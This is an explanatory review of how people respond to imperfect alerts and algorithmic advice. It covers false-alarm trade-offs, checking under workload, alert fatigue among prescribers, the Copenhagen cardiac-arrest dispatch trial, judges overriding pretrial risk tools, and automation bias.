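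Wickens and Colcombe found that an alert with more false alarms can be better if it misses fewer conflicts. Twelve student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching a traffic display, with an alert that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses for every 80 aircraft. Another 12 had an alert with a lower threshold, which made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group was much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89) and tracked more accurately, but responded more slowly in some conditions.

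Four false alarms per miss therefore worked better than an even split, but this is weak evidence for very low thresholds. The comparison spans two separate experiments, and Wickens and Colcombe can't fully explain why detection improved so much when the alert was only slightly better. The PPV was still about 70%, and they warn against extending the result to rare events, where the PPV may be well below 50%. This could explain why Dixon and colleagues found the opposite, since their false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 80% of harmless trials, compared with 47% for the pilots' yes-or-no alert.

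Misses also cause problems, even when users compensate for them. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* compared people working without an alarm with four groups whose alarms were prone to misses and between 69% and 94% reliable. All four groups did the monitoring better than people without an alarm. But the group with the least reliable alarm had to pay more attention to the monitoring, and its performance on another task suffered.

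Some evidence suggests that people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which reducing the PPV from 90% to 70% cut blind compliance (acting on an alert without checking it) by roughly 25%. Reducing the NPV from 98% to 93% was enough to cut blind reliance on silence by the same amount. Gérard and Manzey thought people were trying to avoid missing anything.

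People reacted as strongly to the increase in wrong silences as to the increase in wrong alerts, though it was a quarter of the size in percentage points. The share of silences that were wrong rose from 2% to 7%, and the share of alerts that were wrong rose from 10% to 30%. The relative increases were similar, at 3.5-fold and threefold, so if people notice how many times more often a tool is wrong, they were about equally sensitive to both kinds of error.

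### When users can't check an alert

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60% judged whether containers of the product were faulty. The researchers kept the alarm the same and varied the base rate of faults from about 5% to 82%, which gave PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Any difference in behaviour between the groups therefore came from the base rate, which could also change if a hospital moved a tool from one ward to another.

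In the first experiment, 56 students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers told them the alarm's actual record. The students then had to accept or reject containers without being able to check them, while also doing mental arithmetic. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one.

Of the 21 students whose alerts were correct 70% or 90% of the time, 16 acted on nearly every alert. Of the 35 whose alerts were correct 50% of the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 acted on some, and 3 acted on practically all. This is a strong cry-wolf effect, but it affected fewer than half of the second group.

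This split doesn't show in the averages. Mean compliance rose with the PPV, starting from about 16% of alerts at a PPV of 10%. That looks like probability matching, in which people act on roughly the same share of alerts as are right. Bliss and colleagues had concluded that most of their participants did this. In the chemical plant, most people responded more extremely, and even those who acted on only some alerts usually acted on a larger share than the PPV (66% at a PPV of 50%, for example).

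Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell good alerts from bad ones, because acting on a random share of alerts never beats both acting on all of them and ignoring all of them. If the PPV is 30% and both errors are equally bad, a person who ignores every alert is right 70% of the time, while a person who acts on a random 30% of alerts is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If a miss is instead as bad as 10 false alarms, acting on every alert is best.

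The students who ignored unreliable alarms were therefore behaving sensibly, because the experiment penalised misses and false alarms equally. Ignoring alarms could be a serious mistake where misses are worse. For example, a user of setting A who can't check its alerts should act on all of them if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, even though about 85% of the alerts are false. Manzey and colleagues recommend that organisations order staff to respond to every alarm where misses are much worse than false alarms. Airlines already do this with the system that warns pilots of an imminent collision.

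### When users can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could check any container. A check took about eight seconds and was always accurate, but they couldn't do the arithmetic while checking. Being able to check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Checking was the most common response to an alert at every PPV up to 70%, and no student whose alerts had a PPV of 10% or 30% ignored more than 90% of them.

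People made better decisions about alerts when fewer of the alerts were true. They were right 98% of the time at a PPV of 10% but only 82% of the time at a PPV of 70%, because at 70% they followed more of the alerts without checking. They were also more willing to risk acting on a false alert than to risk ignoring a real one, although the penalty was the same. Most were willing to act on an alert that had a 10% chance of being false (at a PPV of 90%), but they were rarely willing to ignore one that had a 10% chance of being real (at a PPV of 10%).

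Checking alarms took time from the students' other task. At PPVs of 50% or less, they completed about 19% fewer arithmetic problems than in the first experiment. Wiczorek and Manzey write in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that operators of systems with many false alarms face a dilemma, because ignoring alarms harms safety and checking all of them reduces productivity.

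Students ignored more alerts when they had more to do. In the third experiment, students checked only slightly less often when a check took about 14 seconds instead of 8. In the fourth, the check was quick again, but students had a third task. At a PPV of 10%, they now ignored most alerts, and 3 of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30%, checking was still the most common response.

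Workload also affected how often people checked when the alarm was silent. In the second experiment, lowering the NPV from 98% to 93% raised the share of silences that students checked from almost none to about 40%. With the extra task, the same change raised it to only about 9%.

Checking was probably more effective in these experiments than it usually is. A nurse who reads a patient's chart after an alert may still not know whether the patient is deteriorating, and may have to come back later. If checks are slow and often inconclusive, people may behave more like the participants in the first experiment.

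### The wider evidence

Schuler's meta-analysis combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid for one task while doing another. The table gives the slopes of the fitted lines. For example, when PPV is 10 percentage points higher, blind compliance tends to be 7.4 points higher and cross-checking of alerts 5.2 points lower.

| | After an alert | During silence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of how often the tool is right | PPV | NPV |
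| Slope for following without checking | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Slope for cross-checking | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| Where the two lines cross | About 70% | About 60% |
| Articles that measured following without checking | 12 | 9 |
| Articles that measured cross-checking | 3 | 2 |

Checking is more common than blind following below the crossing point and less common above it. The exact crossing points are uncertain because few articles measured cross-checking. The lines are averages over different people, tasks and workloads, so the crossing points don't show that anyone suddenly changes behaviour at 70%. The difference between alerts and silence could also be due to chance (p = 0.37 for blind following and 0.08 for cross-checking).

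Schuler points out that 70% is also roughly the accuracy at which earlier research found that advice starts to improve performance, and suggests that people check when they should. But the earlier figure was for overall accuracy, not PPV, so the match may be a coincidence.

Most studies report one average for a whole experiment, which hides any change as users gain experience. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, followed 41 students through 100 trials of a simulated drone mission. An aid with a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 84% indicated whether photos contained a threat, and the students could check the photos themselves by briefly leaving their steering task. Nobody told them how reliable the aid was.

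Their blind compliance rose from 29% in the first quarter of the experiment to 54% in the last, and their blind reliance on silence rose from 44% to 65%. Hearing some false alarms didn't stop them listening. Their threat-detection scores stayed about the same, but their steering improved, which suggests they used the aid mainly to free up attention.

The average again hid large differences between students. At first, 4 students followed more than 90% of alerts without checking, and 19 did so for fewer than 10%. By the end, each group had 15 or 16 members, so only about a quarter of the students were in between. Schuler and Yang describe following fewer than 10% of alerts as discarding the aid, but the measure doesn't distinguish ignoring every alert from checking every alert.

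### Alert fatigue in prescribing

Experiments last an hour or two, whereas a doctor may see the same kind of warning for years. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reviews studies of prescribing software that warns of problems such as dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians consistently override more than 90% of the warnings about drug interactions. The review attributes this to alert fatigue, meaning that people respond less to alerts when there are too many, or when they are too often irrelevant or fit badly into the work.

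Clinicians can override most warnings and still be paying attention to them. If only 10% of warnings require a change to the prescription, a clinician who reads every warning and always decides correctly will override 90%. To find out whether false alarms do harm, researchers have to measure how often clinicians override the warnings that do require a change.

Alruwaili and colleagues also cite a British primary care study by Slight and colleagues, in which override rates were higher where there were more alerts. Fatigue could explain this, but software that warns more often also usually has a lower threshold and therefore a lower PPV, so a careful prescriber would override more of its warnings even without fatigue. A better test would compare how often prescribers override the same justified warning when it arrives among few others and among many.

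Studies that judged whether overrides were appropriate provide stronger evidence. In a study of American hospitals by Shah and colleagues, clinicians inappropriately overrode fewer warnings about kidney function when the software tailored the warnings to the patient's situation. This suggests that at least some overrides are mistakes and that more relevant alerts can reduce them, but the study doesn't separate the effect of relevance from the effect of fewer alerts.

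### How users' reactions change the best threshold

The table uses the running example of 10,000 cases, 100 of them real. For each setting, it shows the results if users act on every alert, act on a random share of alerts equal to the PPV, or check every alert and always judge it correctly.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| **Users act on every alert** | | |
| Real cases caught | 90 | 70 |
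| Unnecessary actions | 495 | 99 |
| **Users act on a share equal to the PPV** | | |
| Real cases caught | 14 | 29 |
| Unnecessary actions | 76 | 41 |
| **Users check every alert** | | |
| Real cases caught | 90 | 70 |
| Checks | 585 | 169 |

If users match probabilities, B is better than A however bad a miss is, because users catch twice as many real cases and take fewer unnecessary actions. For users who act on every alert, A is better if a miss is worse than 19.8 false alarms. Users who match probabilities would catch even more cases with a threshold higher than B's. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, these users would catch the most cases, about 35 of 100, when setting B's model alerts on about 52 of them and raises about 25 false alarms, which gives a PPV of 67%.

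This matters even if users don't match probabilities exactly. The number of real cases caught equals the number of hits times the share that users act on. A has 90 hits and B has 70, so A catches more only if users act on its alerts at more than about 78% of the rate at which they act on B's. For example, if users act on 90% of B's alerts, they must act on more than 70% of A's for A to catch more.

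If users check every alert, A looks much better. Each extra case it finds requires about 21 more checks, or about 42 minutes if a check takes two minutes. Someone who thinks missing a case is worse than doing those extra checks should choose A, even if a full response to every false alarm would be far too burdensome.

But whether users check alerts depends partly on the threshold, because checking takes time. If staff have time for only 200 checks, they can check all of B's alerts and catch 70 real cases. If they use A and check 200 of its 585 alerts at random, they will catch about 31. The fourth chemical-plant experiment suggests that people who are short of time will also start to ignore alerts with a very low PPV, so a trial with a light workload could make A look better than it would be on a busy ward.

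These calculations leave out the cases that users find without the tool. If users who match probabilities find half of the real cases they didn't catch through alerts, the totals are about 57 for A and 65 for B, and B's advantage falls from 15 cases to about 8. Dixon and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms can also make users watch more closely between alerts, which might help them find some of the cases the tool missed but would take time from their other work.

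The calculations also assume that users ignore alerts at random, but experienced users may be able to tell which alerts are the weakest. If the users of A ignored only the 416 alerts with the lowest scores, they would have as many alerts left as B issues and would catch about as many real cases. But checks aren't perfect, and a user who has just seen 20 false alarms may look less carefully at the next alert. This table alone isn't enough to choose between A and B, but it shows that measuring what users do with alerts can matter as much as measuring the model.

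### Why a threshold can work in one place and fail in another

If people's responses depend on the alerts they have already seen, compliance isn't a fixed property of the user that a developer can measure once. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, build this into mathematical models of a judge who sees risk predictions. They define responsiveness as the probability that the judge follows the tool when it disagrees with the judge's own view. In one model, the judge has a limited capacity for dealing with high-risk predictions:

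responsiveness to the next case = baseline − f(share of earlier cases that the tool flagged as high risk),

where f increases with that share. In another, the judge loses trust after seeing mistakes:

responsiveness to the next case = baseline − f(share of earlier cases in which the judge saw the tool make an error).

Under the capacity model, too many alerts can make a judge less responsive even if every alert is right, whereas under the trust model this happens only if the judge learns that the tool was wrong. Both models give a reason to expect judges to respond less to A than to B, since A flags more cases (5.9% versus 1.7%) and is wrong in more of them (5.1% of all cases versus 1.3%).

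The models give different predictions for a tool that moves to a population with a different base rate. Suppose a hospital tests setting A where the base rate is 1% and then uses it where the base rate is 10%. If sensitivity and specificity don't change, the number of alerts per 10,000 cases rises from 585 to 1,350 and the PPV rises from 15% to 67%. If users respond to PPV, as in the chemical plant, they should follow a larger share of the alerts. If capacity is the problem, they should follow a smaller share. If they respond to the overall error rate, little should change, because it rises only from 5.1% to 5.5%. The hospital can't determine from the original test which of these to expect.

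Even a trial on the right population can give users a different number of alerts than they would see in regular use. Raji and Liu discuss an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. Researchers often use this design to compare similar cases with and without the tool, but it also halves the number of alerts. A user who copes well during the trial could therefore be overwhelmed when the tool covers every case. But in a third model, judges follow the tool more readily when they see it on more of their cases, because they prefer to work consistently.

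Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose separating the effect of a tool on a first-time user from the effect of getting used to it:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is the difference in performance between someone using the tool for the first time and someone who has never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has used it all along and a first-time user facing the same case. Suppose a tool helps new users catch 20 more cases in every 100, but after six months of false alarms it helps them catch only 5 more. The habituation effect is then −15, and a short trial would overstate the long-term benefit fourfold. The habituation effect can also be positive, as when people learn which alerts to believe.

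Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating both effects by giving some people the tool throughout a trial, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Those who stop also show whether using the tool has changed how well people work without it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed took account of how users' behaviour might change with repeated use.

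Both papers use models and simulations, so they show how a trial could mislead but not how often this happens. Direct evidence from court is limited. Imai and colleagues tested whether scores shown in earlier cases affected the Dane County judge's later decisions and found no sign that they did, though they acknowledged the test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

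## Why do professionals ignore advice that beats their own judgement?

A model in Copenhagen caught more cardiac arrests than emergency dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts didn't significantly increase the number they recognised. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, concluded that the dispatchers hadn't complied with the alerts. However, a model that catches more cases than a professional doesn't necessarily give better advice. American judges also often override tools that predict defendants' behaviour, including one that predicted it better than most of the judges did.

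### The Copenhagen trial

The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. When they suspected a cardiac arrest, they sent an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle and told the caller how to give CPR. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, a case study of the Copenhagen tool.

The model processed the audio of each call and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, the software randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send the full response immediately.

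Over 16 months, the researchers randomised 5,242 alerts, showing 2,581 and hiding 2,661. Most were false alarms. The researchers excluded these and some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient, which left 654 confirmed arrests for the main analysis.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
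| Time from alert to recognition | 20 s | 22 s |
| Arrests in which the dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15), but the trial had little room to find a benefit. Even without seeing an alert, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests the model flagged, so the improvement of 10 percentage points that Blomberg and colleagues had planned for was impossible. Dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of all arrests, so the model mostly flagged the ones they would have recognised anyway.

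A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 6.8. A rise of 6.8 points would mean that the alerts had prevented most of the misses they could have. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so anything they learned from the alerts may have helped them when the alerts were hidden. The trial is therefore weak evidence that dispatchers ignored useful advice, although the two-second difference in recognition time suggests that the alerts had little effect.

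### Was ignoring the alerts a mistake?

The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were about arrests.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| PPV | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The model's higher sensitivity may only reflect a lower threshold. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, d′ is about 3.4 for the dispatchers and 3.0 for the model, so the dispatchers were better at telling arrests from other calls. If they had accepted as many false alarms as the model, they would have caught about 93% of arrests. The assumptions may fail for a condition this rare, but sensitivity alone doesn't show that the model's advice was better than the dispatchers' judgement. The model did flag arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them.

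Blomberg and colleagues estimate that heeding every alert would have found 54 more cardiac arrests and required 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 per additional arrest. Both totals include the group whose alerts were hidden from dispatchers, which accounts for 32 of the 54 arrests. Dispatchers who saw an alert missed only 22.

The alerts that would have changed a dispatcher's decision were much less reliable than the average alert. If none of the 54 unrecognised arrests had already received a full response, about 3% of these alerts were correct (54 of 1,573), compared with 17.8% of all alerts. Dispatchers had already recognised most of the real arrests and sent a full response to almost two-thirds of the false alarms.

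By the expected-cost rule, dispatchers should act on every alert if failing to recognise an arrest is worse than sending 28 unnecessary full responses. That seems plausible when a life may be at stake, and the extra responses would have increased emergency dispatches by only 2.7%, or about three a day. But recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee survival. If it saved one patient in 20, recognising the 54 extra arrests would save about three lives, with roughly 560 unnecessary responses for each life saved. This ratio leaves out the benefit of recognising other arrests sooner and the harm to other patients if a physician is busy with a false alarm.

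Heeding every alert was therefore probably right if crews had spare capacity, but it was also reasonable for a dispatcher to doubt an alert. The protocol also made acting on doubtful alerts take more resources than necessary. If dispatchers could respond by asking again whether the patient was breathing normally, finding an extra arrest might take 28 more questions instead of 28 more full responses. Some callers would give the wrong answer, so this would find fewer than 54 extra arrests. Blomberg and colleagues recommend more training for dispatchers and a model with higher specificity.

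### Dispatch tools since the trial

The Copenhagen trial still appears to be the only randomised test of cardiac arrest alerts for dispatchers. *Cardiac Arrest*, a 2025 review, cites it as the evidence on whether such alerts help. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 systematic review, found only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

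Emergency services are adopting AI anyway. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating it, though staff would rather start with routine tasks such as transcription. Seattle's fire department has used software from the Danish company Corti on all 911 medical calls since December 2023, according to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026).

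The Seattle software prompts dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line for less serious problems, as KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) describes. Wrongly following such a prompt may leave a caller without a needed ambulance, while wrongly following a cardiac-arrest alert in Copenhagen sends an unnecessary one, so frequent overrides would be less worrying in Seattle. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo had warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, and that experts want the city to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation.

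### How often do judges follow risk assessments?

American judges often see a risk assessment before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in Dane County in which the judge saw the assessment in a random subset of cases. The assessment used the defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit.

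The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge didn't. The advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the apparent compliance was agreement that would have happened anyway.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations overall, 12% when it recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention. Some of these overrides weren't really the judge's choice, because the researchers counted defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained. The judges did respond to the tool, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

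*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that advisory tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which a sentencing tool in Virginia lost influence over time.

### How to tell a good override from a bad one

An override is justified if the person has information that the tool lacks, and that information moves the probability across the threshold implied by how serious each kind of error is. A single outcome can't show whether an override was justified, so researchers look at many decisions together. For example, releasing a defendant with a 10% risk of missing court may be right even if the defendant then misses court.

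They also have to separate a judge's skill from how strict the judge is. A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends will usually see less misconduct among those released, even if the judge is worse at predicting who will misbehave. Angelova and colleagues deal with this by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the tool.

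Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released miss court or get arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, releasing those 80 instead would have led to two fewer cases of misconduct with the same number of people released.

Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, including those whom the tool would have recommended releasing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that isn't in the data. The Copenhagen study avoided this problem because a national registry showed which calls were about real cardiac arrests, whether or not the dispatcher had recognised them.

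These missing outcomes can determine whether judges appear to do worse than the tool. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who do worse ranges from 0%, if every detained defendant would have misbehaved when released, to 98%, if every one would have behaved well.

The researchers narrowed the range by comparing judges with different release rates, since the court assigned judges to similar defendants almost at random. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants below a certain risk score, and 14% of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90%, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% if the tool released everyone below that score. The researchers did this with many judges and at many scores.

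They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they used their discretion, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. These results depend on the extrapolation being accurate and on judges caring only about misconduct, as the law requires. The results were similar for different types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

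In Dane County, randomisation made it possible to measure the effect of showing the advice without guessing how anyone would have behaved. On average, the cases with and without advice contain the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. If fewer people offend after such a release in one group, the judge must have given cash bail to correspondingly more would-be offenders. Each of these changes removes a miss and also makes one more cash bail justified, so

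change in errors = 2 × change in releases followed by an offence + change in cash bails.

Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, advice reduces releases followed by an offence from 150 to 140 and raises cash bails from 250 to 260. The advice has then prevented 10 errors, regardless of how the people given cash bail would have behaved.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice didn't significantly reduce the judge's errors, and that the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge. This may not contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the researchers made different comparisons. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%, so the tool may have done worse partly because its threshold was too strict. It might still have ranked defendants better than the judge. Also, judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from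 a written report before the hearing, which gave them less chance to learn information the tool didn't have.

### Private information and noise

Professionals often say they override a tool because they know more about the case, and this is true of some judges. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the information the tool used. The judges who beat the tool also beat this model of their own decisions, so the facts they added must have been useful. The judges who did worse than the tool also did worse than the model, which suggests that they were mostly adding noise.

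The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put more importance than the better judges did on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

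Courts might therefore want to restrict overrides by only some judges, but the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones. A court could instead require judges to record the reason for each override and later check which reasons predict misconduct, though missing outcomes would be a problem here too.

The pattern also appears in hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode a test hired worse employees.

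### Different costs and unreliable alerts

People may also override a tool because they disagree with its threshold. This fits the Copenhagen results well, since the model produced many more false alarms than the dispatchers did. Its low PPV could also have made dispatchers less willing to respond, as low PPV did in the chemical-plant experiments.

Disagreement over which errors are worse explains less of what judges do. A judge who only wanted to be stricter than the tool would detain some of the people it recommended releasing, starting with the riskiest, and would follow all of its recommendations to detain. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges detained about 10% of all defendants against the tool's advice and released about 9% against it. A mixture of strict and lenient judges could produce that pattern, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that makes this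 less plausible. In that study, stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than the next-riskiest defendants.

### Loss of confidence after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

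*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The two papers are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose confidence when they see errors, and if professionals are more confident in their own judgement from the start.

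Copenhagen's dispatchers may have lost confidence in the alerts because more than four in five were false. But ignoring a doubtful alert could also have been a reasonable response to its low PPV, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Aversion is a less natural explanation for judges' lenient overrides. A judge's mistake may become obvious after following bad advice to release someone, but nobody finds out if the advice was to detain them. Aversion should therefore make judges distrust mainly recommendations to release, yet they overrode recommendations to detain far more often.

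### Accountability and appearances

A recommendation can also change who gets the blame for a mistake. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This could be because a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice gets less of the blame if that person then commits a crime.

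The same motive could make judges less willing to go against advice to detain someone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow such advice just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so public pressure increased compliance without clearly improving decisions.

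Following advice can also look bad. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to label blurred images. They chose a label, then saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. The freelancers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that a human-resources specialist would help decide who got more work at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy, and for some workers also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

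| | Use of AI hidden | Use of AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose use of AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but they were no more accurate and no better at choosing when to switch. Both they and the workers whose use was not visible would have done better by copying the AI every time. The visible group was 8.6 points less accurate than the AI. Visibility accounts for 2.7 of those points, so concern about appearances explains about a third of the gap. The rest must have other causes, such as overconfidence.

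Almog's model of the decision is that a worker switches when

confidence in own answer ≤ accuracy of the AI − expected penalty for switching.

If switching to the AI's answer carried no penalty, workers should do it whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. When Almog later asked some of the workers to rate others, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on picking accurate partners. A worker who expected the same penalty from an employer would switch only when less than about 52% sure. Workers seemed to fear that using AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Telling them that the specialist had been told about their strong track record didn't help.

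The effect may be larger or smaller in jobs like dispatching ambulances or setting bail, which are very different from labelling images for a stranger. But an employer has to record overrides to evaluate them, and staff may follow good advice less often if they think their manager will see how often they follow it. Telling staff that nobody will use the records to rate them individually might reduce this effect, though Almog didn't test that.

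## When do people follow wrong advice?

The freelancers in Almog's study would have been more accurate if they had always copied the AI, but they would also have copied all its mistakes. Ideally, people would follow the correct advice and reject the rest. In experiments, people often follow wrong advice even when they have the evidence to reject it.

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to a system's output and too little to conflicting evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the two errors that this bias causes. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as recalling a healthy woman because software marked a harmless spot on her mammogram. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the tool didn't flag it, such as missing a tumour that the software didn't mark.

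Following wrong advice is bias if the person had, or could easily have found, information that should have changed the decision. For someone who can't check the advice and would do worse alone, following it can be the best policy, even if it is sometimes wrong.

### Why people miss the errors

Researchers have proposed several reasons people follow wrong advice. People may check less because checking takes effort and rarely finds an error, or they may turn their attention to other work. A run of correct advice may also make them too confident in the tool.

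*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested these ideas with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings before ordering a repair, but they also had two side tasks. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it.

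In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Skipped checks explain only some of these errors, since 11 of the 18 students had opened all the readings they needed. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some students were "looking but not seeing".

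In a second experiment to test this, the simulation stopped after the final decision and 88 students were asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't checked everything, four had opened all the readings but couldn't recall them correctly, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid. A software log showing that a user opened the evidence therefore doesn't establish that the user took it in.

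The second experiment also varied what students had seen before the final error. The table shows how many followed it.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Aid had never been wrong | Aid had been wrong once, at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid make one earlier mistake reduced the share of students who followed its final wrong diagnosis from 20% to 4.5%. The number of correct diagnoses the aid gave made no significant difference. Students' trust rose as the aid continued to be right, but those who had never seen it fail made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. This is evidence against the idea that a longer run of good advice makes people careless, although the longest session lasted only two hours and people may use a real tool for years.

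The early mistake also had a lasting effect on how much students checked. Those who saw it regained their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who hadn't seen a mistake.

People also check less thoroughly when checking is harder. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

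The type of advice may also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft made worse decisions with wrong advice than with no aid, even though they could feel that the aircraft's behaviour contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only showed where the ice was. In the life-support simulation, however, students were about as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis whether the aid only named the fault, also listed the steps to take, or listed the steps and carried them out.

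### Experiments with planted errors

A tool's natural mistakes are often rare and tend to occur on difficult cases, so researchers often plant errors in the advice. They can then compare how people handle similar cases with right and wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

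*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 20 radiology residents. Each resident read 15 written descriptions of invented breast-imaging cases and saw an AI estimate of the cancer risk for each. About half of the estimates were wrong. The table shows how often readers in each experiment were right.

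| | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating mammograms (2023)** | | |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
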